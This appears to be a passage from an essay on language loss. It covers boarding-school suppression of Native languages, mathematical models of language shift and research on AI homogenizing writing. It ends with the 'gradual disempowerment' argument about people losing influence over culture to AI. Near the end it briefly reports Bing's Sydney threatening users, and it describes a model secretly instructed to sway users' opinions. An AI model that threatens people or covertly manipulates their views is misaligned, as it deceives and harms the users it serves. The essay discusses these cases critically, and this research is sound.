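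The benefits of recovering a language are also an inexact measure of the harm of growing up without it. Part of what the Barngarla participants enjoyed was the pride of restoring what others had tried to destroy, which someone who had spoken Barngarla from birth would never have felt. But the benefits can also be smaller than the harm, because a weekly class cannot give an adult a childhood in the language. Even if a trial found that classes made no difference, the learners might have been better off growing up with both languages.

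Someone who enjoys a class may have been no worse off without it. Davis might be glad he went to a Yiddish class, but he might have enjoyed doing something else just as much.

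## Does it matter whether a language was taken or given up?

The Barngarla learners took pride in restoring a language that others had tried to destroy. A family that stopped speaking its language to get better jobs has no such wrong to undo. But a great-grandchild who speaks only English may be equally content in either case, so it is not obvious that force makes the loss worse for her.

### The boarding schools

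Between 1819 and 1969 the US government ran or supported boarding schools that tried to assimilate Native children. In December 1890 soldiers took 104 Hopi children from their families at Third Mesa, in Arizona, and sent them to one of these schools. Four years later, cavalry arrested 19 Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children, and the government held them on Alcatraz until September 1895.

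Newland (2024) tells this story at the start of *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II*, the Interior Department's final report on the schools. The investigators identified 417 schools and the names of 18,624 children who had entered them. At least 973 children died while attending. Religious organizations operated about half of the schools. Newland concluded that the government had deliberately tried to assimilate the children, at first as part of a broader effort to acquire Native land. This is close to what Lemkin meant by destroying a nation by destroying the foundations of its life.

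Department officials also held public meetings in 12 places, where former pupils and their families described the schools. Staff had washed children's mouths with lye soap or beaten them for speaking their own languages, even if they knew no English. Many former pupils were so traumatized that they would not let younger generations learn their languages. Deb Haaland, then the interior secretary, said the same had happened in her family. A participant in Montana, whose grandparents grew up speaking Salish and went to a boarding school, said, "I will never have the privilege of having a dream in Salish."

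The speakers at these meetings had chosen to attend, and the report doesn't count how many former pupils kept their language from their children. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how the punishments worked than of how often they had this effect. It shows that the punishments could influence former pupils long after they left school, so that a mother might speak only English to her baby even with no teacher nearby.

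The schools may also have spread English indirectly. Several former pupils said they met their husbands or wives at school, where children came from many tribes. A couple from different tribes may have shared no language but English.

Similar things happened to some Spanish speakers in ordinary American schools. Haynes describes interviews with immigrants whose teachers had punished them for speaking even a word of Spanish, and had told some that the language was "dirty". Many said they gave up Spanish when they raised their own children.

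It is hard to say whether these parents gave up their languages freely. Nobody was there to make them speak English to their babies, and they did it to spare the children what they had suffered. The Dahalo father was also thinking of his sons' interests. So even when a language was clearly taken by force, the last step in losing it may be a loving parent's decision.

### Parents who choose another language

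The families of Korean laborers in Hawaii came closer to giving up their language by choice. *Language Loss and Injustice* (Song 2022), a philosophy dissertation, discusses Myung-sup Byun's research on them. The laborers began arriving in 1902 to work on sugar plantations. Most were poor, many could not read, and they had trouble understanding English at work. Because the language barrier had made their lives so hard, they urged their children to learn English. The children thought English was the key to success in America and doubted they had much practical need for Korean. They grew up speaking only English, while most of their parents spoke only Korean.

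Song thinks it was reasonable for such families to value English more than Korean. No child in this account is beaten for speaking Korean, but the parents did not choose the conditions that made English so valuable, and they had received no official help to learn it.

The journalist Sophia Smith Galer covers both kinds of case in *How to Kill a Language* (2026). She uses the word "linguicide" for language death whether it results from active effort or from neglect, according to *What we lose when a language dies*, Gallagher's (2026) review for the New Statesman. Her example of active effort is Turkey's long repression of Kurdish. Neglect has contributed to the decline of many Italian dialects. They receive public money, but mostly as museum pieces, and there is little serious attempt to get people speaking them again. Smith Galer grew up in London hearing her grandmother speak one of these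 dialects.

"Killing" is a good description of what Turkey tried to do to Kurdish. It is less clear that the word fits Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana that Smith Galer also writes about. A changing climate is driving some Dagbani speakers to move, and they learn new languages to make a living where they settle. To say that neglect killed a language, we need to identify someone who had a duty to look after it, as a nurse has a duty to look after a patient. Sometimes we can identify a government that taxes everyone and has decided to pay for schools in only one language, even if it has banned nothing.

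Haynes quotes James Crawford, who writes about language policy: "Language death does not happen in privileged communities." There is a lot of truth in this, because people with money and power rarely need to learn someone else's language to get a job. But that doesn't mean everyone else who changes languages was forced to. Ladefoged and Krishnan would add that many speakers wanted what the new language offered.

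### A language can shrink without force

Two applied mathematicians at Cornell University showed how a language could die out through many individual decisions. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, a one-page paper in *Nature*, imagined a population in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages. A share x of the people speak the first language and the remaining 1 − x speak the second. The first language has a status s between 0 and 1, which represents the social and economic opportunities it gives its speakers. The second has status 1 − s. People are more likely to switch to a language if it has more speakers or higher status:

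dx/dt = c[(1 − x)xᵃs − x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)]

The left side, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first language's share changes. The constant c sets the overall speed of switching, and a determines how strongly people respond to the number of speakers. In the bracket, the term before the minus sign represents people joining the first language, and the term after it represents people leaving.

Suppose 40 percent of people speak one of the two languages and its status is 0.4. Abrams and Strogatz estimated the exponent a at about 1.31, and 0.4 to the power 1.31 is about 0.301, so the language gains speakers at a rate of 0.6 × 0.301 × 0.4 × c, or about 0.072c. Since 0.6 to the power 1.31 is about 0.512, it loses them at a rate of 0.4 × 0.512 × 0.6 × c, or about 0.123c. Its share falls, which makes it even less attractive. At this status, it would avoid decline only if at least about 79 percent of people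 already spoke it.

Other starting points give different results:

| Share of speakers | Status | Gains | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.072c | 0.123c | Shrinks |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.090c | 0.102c | Shrinks |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.102c | 0.090c | Grows |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.108c | 0.082c | Grows |

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. One was Sutherland, where Dorian studied Gaelic. The estimates of *a* were fairly similar across regions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If *a* is greater than 1, one language always eventually takes over.

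The close fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each curve had four adjustable numbers and could match many smooth declines. Abrams and Strogatz also worked out each language's status from how its share of speakers had changed, so the fit can't show that low status caused the decline.

Still, the model helps explain why force and choice are hard to separate. It has no term for force, and s reflects a language's status but not the reason it is low. Teachers who beat children for speaking a language can lower its status, and so can a factory that hires only English speakers.

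Force can also start a decline that continues after the force ends. Suppose two languages have equal status and 60 percent of people speak one of them. Left alone, that language would grow. If a government bans it until only 40 percent speak it, then lifts the ban and restores its status, the language keeps shrinking. The parents who now give it up aren't forced to, but they would probably have kept it without the ban. So to know whether someone took a language from a community, we may need to look at events before today's parents were born.

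### What changes when people can speak both

The main criticism of the model is that it leaves out bilinguals. The linguist Dennis Baron made this complaint in a mailing-list post, *'Status' drives extinction of languages* (Baron, 2008). He also mocked Abrams and Strogatz for bothering to state that nobody adopts a language that has no speakers. The Barngarla did adopt such a language, so the assumption is not always true.

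Leaving out bilinguals matters because a Gaelic speaker who learns English does not have to stop speaking Gaelic. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but thought most had, until recently, consisted of two groups that rarely mixed.

*Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reviews later models that include bilinguals, among them one that Mira helped develop. In that model, some of the people who learn the other language keep their own, and the share who do so depends on how similar the two languages seem to their speakers. If the languages seem similar enough and neither has much higher status, both can survive indefinitely alongside a bilingual group.

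Seoane and Mira applied this model to Galicia, in northwestern Spain, using a 2008 survey that asked people how much they spoke Galician and Spanish. They compared age groups to estimate how use had changed over time. The results were consistent with lasting bilingualism, though the model left the eventual size of each language group very uncertain. Galician and Spanish are closely related, so the result may not apply to a pair like Hopi and English.

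Other models are less encouraging. In one by James Minett and William Wang, people have to become bilingual before they can switch completely, and one language still dies. The results differ partly because Minett and Wang assumed that only monolinguals give others an incentive to learn a language, whereas in Mira's model bilinguals do so too. Els Heinsalu and her colleagues then varied how much bilinguals contributed to that incentive, and found that both languages could last if bilinguals contributed enough and few people stopped being bilingual. Seoane and Mira take this to mean that being bilingual has to bring some advantage of its own.

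Whether a language survives also depends on who people know. When everyone is closely connected, adding bilinguals to the model can make a language die sooner. When people live in tight communities with few links between them, both languages can survive, with bilinguals in between.

Vázquez, Castelló and San Miguel (2010), in *Agent Based Models of Language Competition*, write that monolinguals are "forced" to use both languages if they want to talk to monolinguals of the other one. By "forced" they mean only that the two groups could not talk otherwise. Nobody is threatening a shopkeeper whose customers all speak English, but she is under the same kind of pressure.

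These models don't show that any particular language could have been saved. But if two languages can coexist when bilingualism has advantages, parents' decisions depend partly on whether schools and employers reward it. Parents may freely choose English over Hopi and still have a complaint against a government that made it hard to keep both.

### Injustice without a culprit

Song argues that such parents may be victims of injustice even if nobody in particular has wronged them. Song draws on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary people following accepted rules can together put others at an unfair disadvantage. Young called this structural injustice.

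One of Song's examples is set in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Some Arabic speakers walk into a room, and a Dutch speaker tells her friend with a smirk that Arabic "sounds interesting". The Arabic speakers don't hear her. The remark harms nobody, and she has every right to make it. But if thousands of people make similar remarks, they help keep Arabic's status low and give its speakers more reason to raise their children in Dutch.

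According to Song, structural linguistic injustice occurs when everyday behavior of this kind ranks groups of speakers and exposes the lower-ranked groups to serious harm. The harm is "abrupt language loss", in which a family changes languages within a single generation, as the Korean families in Hawaii did. The parents had little contact with the wider society, and Byun reported that even American-born Koreans whose first language was English came to feel they could not fully assimilate.

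If nobody is to blame for the loss of a language, it may be unclear who should act. Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, and that those with more power should do more. Song thinks governments with a history of suppressing languages should give endangered ones more than their share. If a tenth of the population speaks an endangered language, it could receive well over a tenth of the money for language services, since the aim is for both it and the majority language to last.

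The theory has to distinguish injustice from the ordinary disadvantages of being few. In the second row of the table, the smaller language shrinks even though the two languages have equal status. Its speakers are at a disadvantage only because they have fewer people to talk to. Song could reply that this disadvantage becomes unjust if the majority could easily help and doesn't. But the injustice would then depend on what people owe to small languages, which is what defenders of language shift dispute.

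Song's argument, like Nowak's, covers the generations that live through the change of language, such as the Korean parents and children who cannot talk to each other properly, but it has little bearing on a great-grandchild.

### What force changes for descendants

Imagine two women who speak only English and are happy with their lives. Soldiers took one woman's great-grandmother to a boarding school, while the other woman's great-grandmother moved to a city to find work. Neither woman speaks her ancestors' language. If they know equally little about what they are missing, the missing language itself is an equal loss for both.

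But people who are forced to give up a language usually lose more than the language. Former pupils told Newland's department that years away from their parents had left them less able to show affection to their own children. One person could not remember their mother ever hugging them, and said their father blamed the schools. This kind of harm can affect descendants who never think about the language.

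The children may also have received less in return. Parents who change languages for work and schooling expect their children to benefit, and the children often do. Newland found that the boarding schools relied heavily on the children's labor, and a former pupil in South Dakota said that school had not prepared them for higher education. Some pupils did value the friendships they made there, and one man recalled his mother explaining that these made people reluctant to criticize their old school. Still, the argument that language shift improves children's prospects is much weaker if they spent their school days hauling brush and plucking chickens.

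These differences don't prove that every forced loss is worse for descendants. A strict school might have taught English well and led to good careers, while a family that moved willingly might have ended up poor and lonely.

The non-identity problem also arises here, since most descendants of couples who met at boarding school would not exist without the schools. But a claim to repair need not depend on being worse off. If a thief stole your grandmother's painting before you were born, you could have a right to it as her heir, even if you never missed it. You would have no such right if she had sold it, though you would still be without the painting. Similarly, the government may have owed something to the children it punished, and if it never made amends, their descendants or their people may have inherited the claim. The Korean laborers' descendants have no similar claim based on force,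 though on Song's view they may have one based on unfair conditions.

A language is harder to return than a painting, but governments can pay for teachers. Newland recommended a formal apology and funding for several kinds of repair, including language revival. He thought the funding should at least match what Congress had made available for the schools and related policies between 1871 and 1969, more than $23.3 billion in 2023 dollars. He also describes a Canadian settlement that compensated groups, as at Timber Creek, with the government agreeing to pay C$2.8 billion to 325 First Nations bands for the loss of language and culture.

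Song thinks that a group's claim to have its language revived can lapse. The idea comes from Waldron, who argued that changed circumstances can remove the case for correcting an old injustice. If a group had assimilated completely and its members had no remaining complaints about how others treated them, Song thinks justice would no longer require reviving its language. But Song doubts that assimilation often goes this far. Others may still treat members as impostors when they speak the new language, as the writer Frantz Fanon said happened to French speakers from Martinique. The group may also still have less power, or good reason to distrust the government.

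This view has the uncomfortable result that a government could escape the duty to revive a language by assimilating its speakers thoroughly enough. Treating repair as something the government still owes avoids this, because the obligation remains even if the descendants forget about it. But the descendants may not want that repair to take the form of language lessons. Even if a contented great-grandchild has no interest in learning Salish, the government could still owe her people a school where her cousins can learn it.

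## What AI has been shown to do to language and culture

People are free to reject wording that an AI system suggests, and those who accept it usually do so to save time or to sound better. Any effect on their language therefore comes from many small choices, as in most language shift. Suggesting words is one form of AI mediation, in which communication, learning or cultural choice passes through an AI system that drafts, translates, selects or recommends. Researchers have mainly looked for homogenization, a fall in the variety of what different people write, say, make or do. They have found it in several kinds of writing, usually to a modest degree, but know much less about how AI affects small languages.

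### Writing about Diwali

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether AI suggestions make Indian writers sound more American. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in the same country since birth. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they wrote. Up to ten suggested words appeared in gray whenever the writer paused, and the writer could accept them by pressing one key.

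To measure similarity, the researchers used another OpenAI model to turn each piece into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They compared every Indian piece with every American piece on the same topic by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and reaches its maximum of 1 when they point in the same direction. The average was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did.

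That rise doesn't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared the two groups' essays when only one group had AI suggestions. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had them and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. This suggests that GPT-4o moved Indian writing toward the way Americans already wrote, though the difference between the two figures is small. The results are also less certain than the statistics imply, because the analysis treats thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them.

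Another test also found that AI suggestions made Indian and American writing harder to tell apart. The researchers trained a simple program to guess from a piece's embedding whether an Indian or an American wrote it. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided writing and 83.5 percent for writing with suggestions. For the emails, where writers had no reason to mention festivals or food, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the writers who had suggestions. Corrected grammar does not explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

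One Indian participant, writing about the festival of Diwali without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but wrote mostly about sweets, new clothes, gifts and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could also describe Christmas.

There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian participants with suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, while none without suggestions did. Its first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas was almost the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24).

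A model's suggestions may also affect people's opinions. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily about a *Nature* feature, describes an experiment in which a model had secret instructions to favor or oppose social media. Its suggestions influenced what people wrote, and a survey weeks later found that they still influenced people's views.

### Polishing a text

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for homogenization on a much larger scale, in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Most of the texts were Reddit stories, community news articles from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and tracked the variance of the scores from month to month. Variance measures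 how widely scores spread around their average, and would be zero if every text were equally complex.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections. AI may not have been the only cause, because the variance among abstracts was already falling, though it fell faster afterwards. For Reddit and the abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variance, but for Patch the link was too weak to rule out chance.

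Clearer evidence comes from a controlled test in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11 to 29 percent. The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning, and 87 percent scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. These scores aren't comparable with those from the Diwali experiment, which used a different embedding model. The three models are also now old, and current ones may reduce variation by more or by less.

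Nowak argues that how people say something can be part of what they are doing. If so, keeping the meaning is not enough. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes another part of the research, which used writing by people who had filled in questionnaires about their personal traits. Those traits were harder to infer from the writing after a model had edited it. This could hinder a doctor looking for signs of depression, but a job applicant may be glad that an employer can't guess her politics.

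### More good ideas, less variety

Similar prose would matter less if people still had different ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) tested whether they do by combining 19 studies that compared creative work done with and without AI. The work done with AI was more alike, by a small but statistically significant amount. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. At that size, a random similarity score from the group using AI would be higher than one from the group without it about 59 percent of the time.

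According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the effect was strongest when people were solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker in very open-ended tasks, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. It also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. In a few studies, people's ideas still seemed more alike on a new task after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary because so few studies tested it.

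Switching to another chatbot may not help much. In a study Dolan also describes, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Most models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyzed four earlier studies and found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all four.

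Each person may still be better off using AI. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) mentions an experiment in which writers who received ideas from a model produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories as a group were more alike. A writer who wants one good story has little reason to turn down the help, but as with language shift, a choice that benefits each person can reduce variety for everyone.

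### "Emphasize" in 34 languages

Most of this research is about English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that AI models overuse in many languages and checked whether journalists had begun to use them more. For each language, he took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had a version of GPT-4.1 complete the first half of each. He then compared the first dozen words of each completion with what the journalist had written. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the journalists' own.

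Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Juzek suggests that models may learn a preference mainly from English and carry it over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

He then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in the news before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, for an average increase of 15.1 percent. The largest rises were 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German. Words that the model and journalists used about equally often became 4.5 percent less common on average.

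Juzek acknowledges that these are only correlations. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sites in the data may have changed. The overused words also became 33 percent less common in Persian and 30 percent less common in Japanese. If something other than AI caused those declines, it could have caused some of the increases too.

Scientific writing has changed more. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of articles from the publisher MDPI containing the word "underscores" rose from 0.8 percent in 2021 to 22.8 percent in 2025. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) points out that such shifts affect only slightly more than a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in scientific papers. This comparison probably understates the change,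 because most of those distinct words must be rarely used names, symbols and misspellings.

Counts like these can show that AI is influencing how people write, but not that writing is becoming less varied. If all scientists wrote "shows" and half of them switched to "underscores", scientific writing would become more varied.

### Do people talk like chatbots?

A word may become more common in writing just because AI wrote more of the text, so unscripted speech is better evidence of whether people's own habits are changing.

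*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), a study led by Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, found that people on podcasts said "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release than the researchers estimated they would have without it. The study covered about 740,000 hours of podcasts, according to Xie and Alanwar. To make the estimate, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed a similar path before the release. The same happened in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though speakers may have read some of those from a script. When the researchers ran the same test on the comparison words, they very rarely found a gap as large as the one for "delve" in the talks.

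*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) reports more mixed results from 22 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts. Taken together, 20 words that AI overuses became roughly a quarter more common after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. But only five of the words had a statistically significant increase, and two others, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly less common. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but this was not significant because the word appeared so rarely, roughly 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards.

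The two studies therefore disagree less about "delve" than they seem to, since the smaller one could easily have missed a real change. One of the five words that became more common in the smaller study was "align", which people may have said more often because they were discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A single podcast, Lex Fridman's, also supplied about a fifth of that study's words from before 2022 and almost a third of those from afterwards, so his guests' vocabulary could have affected the totals.

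Juzek, who worked on the second study, told the Reuters Institute in *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show" and that natural language change is another possible explanation. People have still probably picked up a few words from AI, but this is far short of talking alike.

### When AI works badly in a small language

None of the 34 languages in Juzek's study is close to dying. He suspects that homogenization will be strongest in languages with little digital text, but he can't test this with his data. According to the Reuters Institute, models generally work worse in smaller languages and those that people speak more than they write.

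*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) explains how AI could speed up language shift, using the example of Hakka, a Chinese language that many families in Taiwan have stopped passing on. Suppose a woman who speaks Hakka with her mother asks a chatbot for help with a tax form. If it misunderstands her Hakka but answers well in Mandarin, she will probably use Mandarin next time, and then for other tasks. In Abrams and Strogatz's model of language competition, AI would have lowered Hakka's status, even if she thinks no less of the language.

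If people write less Hakka, developers have less of it to train models on. The models may then fall further behind in Hakka, which may give people another reason to use Mandarin.

Chang presents this as a plausible mechanism, not as proof that AI has caused Hakka to decline. Surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016, all of which predate chatbots, linked the loss of Hakka to television, intermarriage and moving away from Hakka-speaking areas. The woman might have filled in her tax form in Mandarin anyway. Chang therefore attributes to AI only the switching by people who would have kept using Hakka if AI had worked equally well in it. Nobody has yet measured how common this is.

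Even a model that works well could reduce variety within a language. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) notes that models learn mostly from formal writing, which can differ greatly from how people speak. In Kannada, a major language of southern India, people in Bengaluru call money *duddu*, while people in Dharwad call it *rokka*. If a writing tool's training text contained *duddu* far more often than *rokka*, the tool might treat *rokka* as a mistake. A Dharwad child who used it for schoolwork would still speak Kannada but might lose some of her grandparents' dialect.

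### How AI could help

The same technology could make small languages more useful. With good translation, the woman in Taiwan could read the tax rules in Hakka, and with good speech recognition, she could ask questions aloud in Hakka even if she had never learned to write it. Chang suggests that people who know little Hakka could start in Mandarin, with Hakka words, recordings and explanations introduced gradually.

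AI might especially help a granddaughter who understands the old language but answers in the majority one. She could practice speaking it with AI, without the kind of shaming that many Latinos with little Spanish described to Pew. But AI translation could also remove her reason to practice. If her phone translates her grandmother's stories well enough, she may never learn to follow them herself, and will miss the jokes that don't translate.

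The benefits may go mainly to languages that are already large. India has 22 official languages, and Madva and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 900 million people would be using the internet in Indian languages by 2025. Companies have an obvious reason to serve the biggest of these languages, but much less reason to serve the thousands of smaller languages and dialects, some of which have hardly any written text to train AI on.

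A dormant language is harder still for a language model, because even an old dictionary as good as the one the Barngarla used gives it very little to learn from. If a chatbot filled the gaps with invented words or English grammar, learners would have no fluent speaker to correct it. The Barngarla class also had to invent words, but they knew they were doing so and made the decision themselves.

Chang argues that AI cannot replace the family relationships through which children learn a language. The amount of text produced is also a poor measure of success, since a model can generate any amount of Hakka that nobody reads. A better measure would be whether people use Hakka for more things than before and keep doing so after the novelty has worn off.

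### Reasons to expect less homogenization

Liu reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes research by Geng and Trotta in which several typical AI words became much less common in early 2024, once people knew that models overused them. Others, such as "significant", kept becoming more common, perhaps because nobody noticed them.

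Writing can also become less varied when people avoid habits associated with AI. Alex Mahadevan, a journalist who likes the em dash, told the Reuters Institute that each time he uses one, he now has to consider whether readers will think AI wrote the sentence. If he gives up the dash, his writing will sound a little less like him, even if he never uses a chatbot.

Culture may also produce new variety as fast as it loses the old. The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whom Liu cites, observes that new small-scale cultures have kept appearing during globalization, even as the number of languages has fallen. Gamers and music fans invent their own slang, and AI might help such groups make more of their own songs and jokes. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up the same, but it is less comforting to someone who wants a particular language to last, since new slang doesn't restore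 a lost language such as Eyak.

Developers can also make models' output more varied. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a training method called DARLING. Liu explains that it rewards both quality and diversity, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards only correct answers. Increasing the randomness of the output is not enough on its own, since Wenger and Kenett found that this produced nonsense.

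The effect also depends on how people use a model. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a model asked people questions about their ideas, and the ideas became more diverse. Such results show that using AI doesn't inevitably homogenize ideas, but the products most people use might still do so, because companies and many users may care more about speed and convenience.

### No study yet spans a generation

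ChatGPT has been available for only four years. The participants in the Diwali experiment were in their mid-thirties on average and grew up without it. Someone who leaves Laxmi out of a short essay still knows who she is and can tell her children about her.

No study of AI yet spans a generation, so none shows a loss that descendants don't feel. The research has also mostly measured what people write and say, which can't show whether they miss anything.

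Researchers have huge collections of writing from before ChatGPT, which they can eventually compare with the writing of people who grew up using AI. They have far less early material in languages that are mostly spoken rather than written, such as Hakka. Anyone who wants to make the same comparison for Hakka should be recording grandparents and grandchildren now.

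## Does the language precedent carry over to AI?

No study of AI yet spans a generation, so any argument about whether descendants would miss what AI displaced has to draw on other cases. AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make the best-known argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They expect this slow loss, which they call gradual disempowerment, to happen as AI takes over the work that gave people their influence.

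### How people could lose influence over culture

Culture has always depended on people, for example to write songs, recommend them, and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on all of these roles. It can write songs very cheaply and tailor them to each listener, and recommendation systems already select much of what people hear. AI can also be the audience, or the friend someone discusses a song with. People lose some say over which songs and ideas spread with each role they give up.

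AI could also remove a limit on how harmful a culture can be, as Kulveit explains in a follow-up post, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the community that believed it. But if ideas can spread from one AI system to another, a harmful idea can survive even if it kills the people who believe it.

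One reader objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread, yet those ideas have not become deadly to the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a culture of AI systems would necessarily turn against people, but Kulveit's argument shows only that people would lose a protection they have always had.

People might lose influence over culture to AI without it looking like a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous artists whose work flourishes while their people's influence shrinks. A painter might sell her work to museums around the world while a distant government decides what happens to her people's land. Similarly, people might make more music than ever but have less and less effect on what most of the world hears and believes. But Indigenous peoples lost much of their influence through conquest,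 so their history doesn't show that people could lose it through convenience. Language shift is a better precedent for that, because it can happen without force.

The Point's *On Preservation* suggests that the idea of merit could lose its meaning, as counting coup did for the Crow once they lived on a reservation. If young people grow up with machines that offer to do every task, doing the work yourself may come to seem like a hobby, such as using a typewriter, and earn no respect.

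Kulveit predicts in his post that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good. That would be an unfelt loss on a very large scale, but he offers no evidence that it would happen.

### Two papers from 2026

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture, until that culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. Sahoo is most concerned about AI companions, tutors and debating partners, because people work out what they value by talking to others. This is the paper's closest parallel to language shift, since children also learn a language mainly from the people who talk to them.

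Sahoo calls the loss "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in their culture may feel like a change of mind. This is plausible, and it resembles what happens to a great-grandchild who doesn't want to speak the old language. But Sahoo does not test it. The paper cites Sahoo's own *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which describes a possible future around 2049.

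One of Sahoo's main examples counts against the claim. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten some users and declare its love for others, while calling itself Sydney. Sahoo describes this as memetic capture on a small scale, because accounts of Sydney went into the training data of later models, and people could then get other companies' models to behave in the same way. But Sahoo's definition requires that people be unable to recognize what is happening, and newspapers were writing about Sydney within weeks.

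The paper's more useful contribution is a set of measures that don't rely on anyone noticing a loss. One is the share of people's social time spent with other people rather than AI. Someone who spends three hours a day with people and one with AI would score 0.75. The measure is crude, since a girl who practices Hakka with a chatbot so she can talk to her grandmother would lower her score while she practiced. But it could show a change that everyone involved had come to consider normal.

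Another measure divides the variety of what AI produces by the variety of what people produce. It measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when there are more kinds of thing and they are more evenly common. Suppose people in a town write eight equally common kinds of eulogy (3 bits of entropy) and AI writes four (2 bits). The score is 2/3. If people then pick up AI's habits and write only four kinds, the score rises to 1, although the town now has fewer kinds of eulogy. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline could shrink in this way and would then need adjusting. People's informal baselines shift in the same way when each generation judges its culture by what it grew up with.

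Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that variety means little until someone decides which differences matter. A model's stories might use a wide vocabulary and still all have the same plot. To illustrate this, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening said otherwise, the nurse was typically a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the text to make the nurse a woman.

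Rios-Sialer also claims that if models offer people too little variety, people will become less able to interpret their own experiences or imagine alternatives, and that many small losses of this kind add up to gradual disempowerment. If so, people might be content partly because it never occurred to them that they could live differently. The experiment examined a model's writing, not its effect on readers. Still, the experiment and the measured homogenization of people's writing make the claim worth testing in readers.

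### Where the parallel holds

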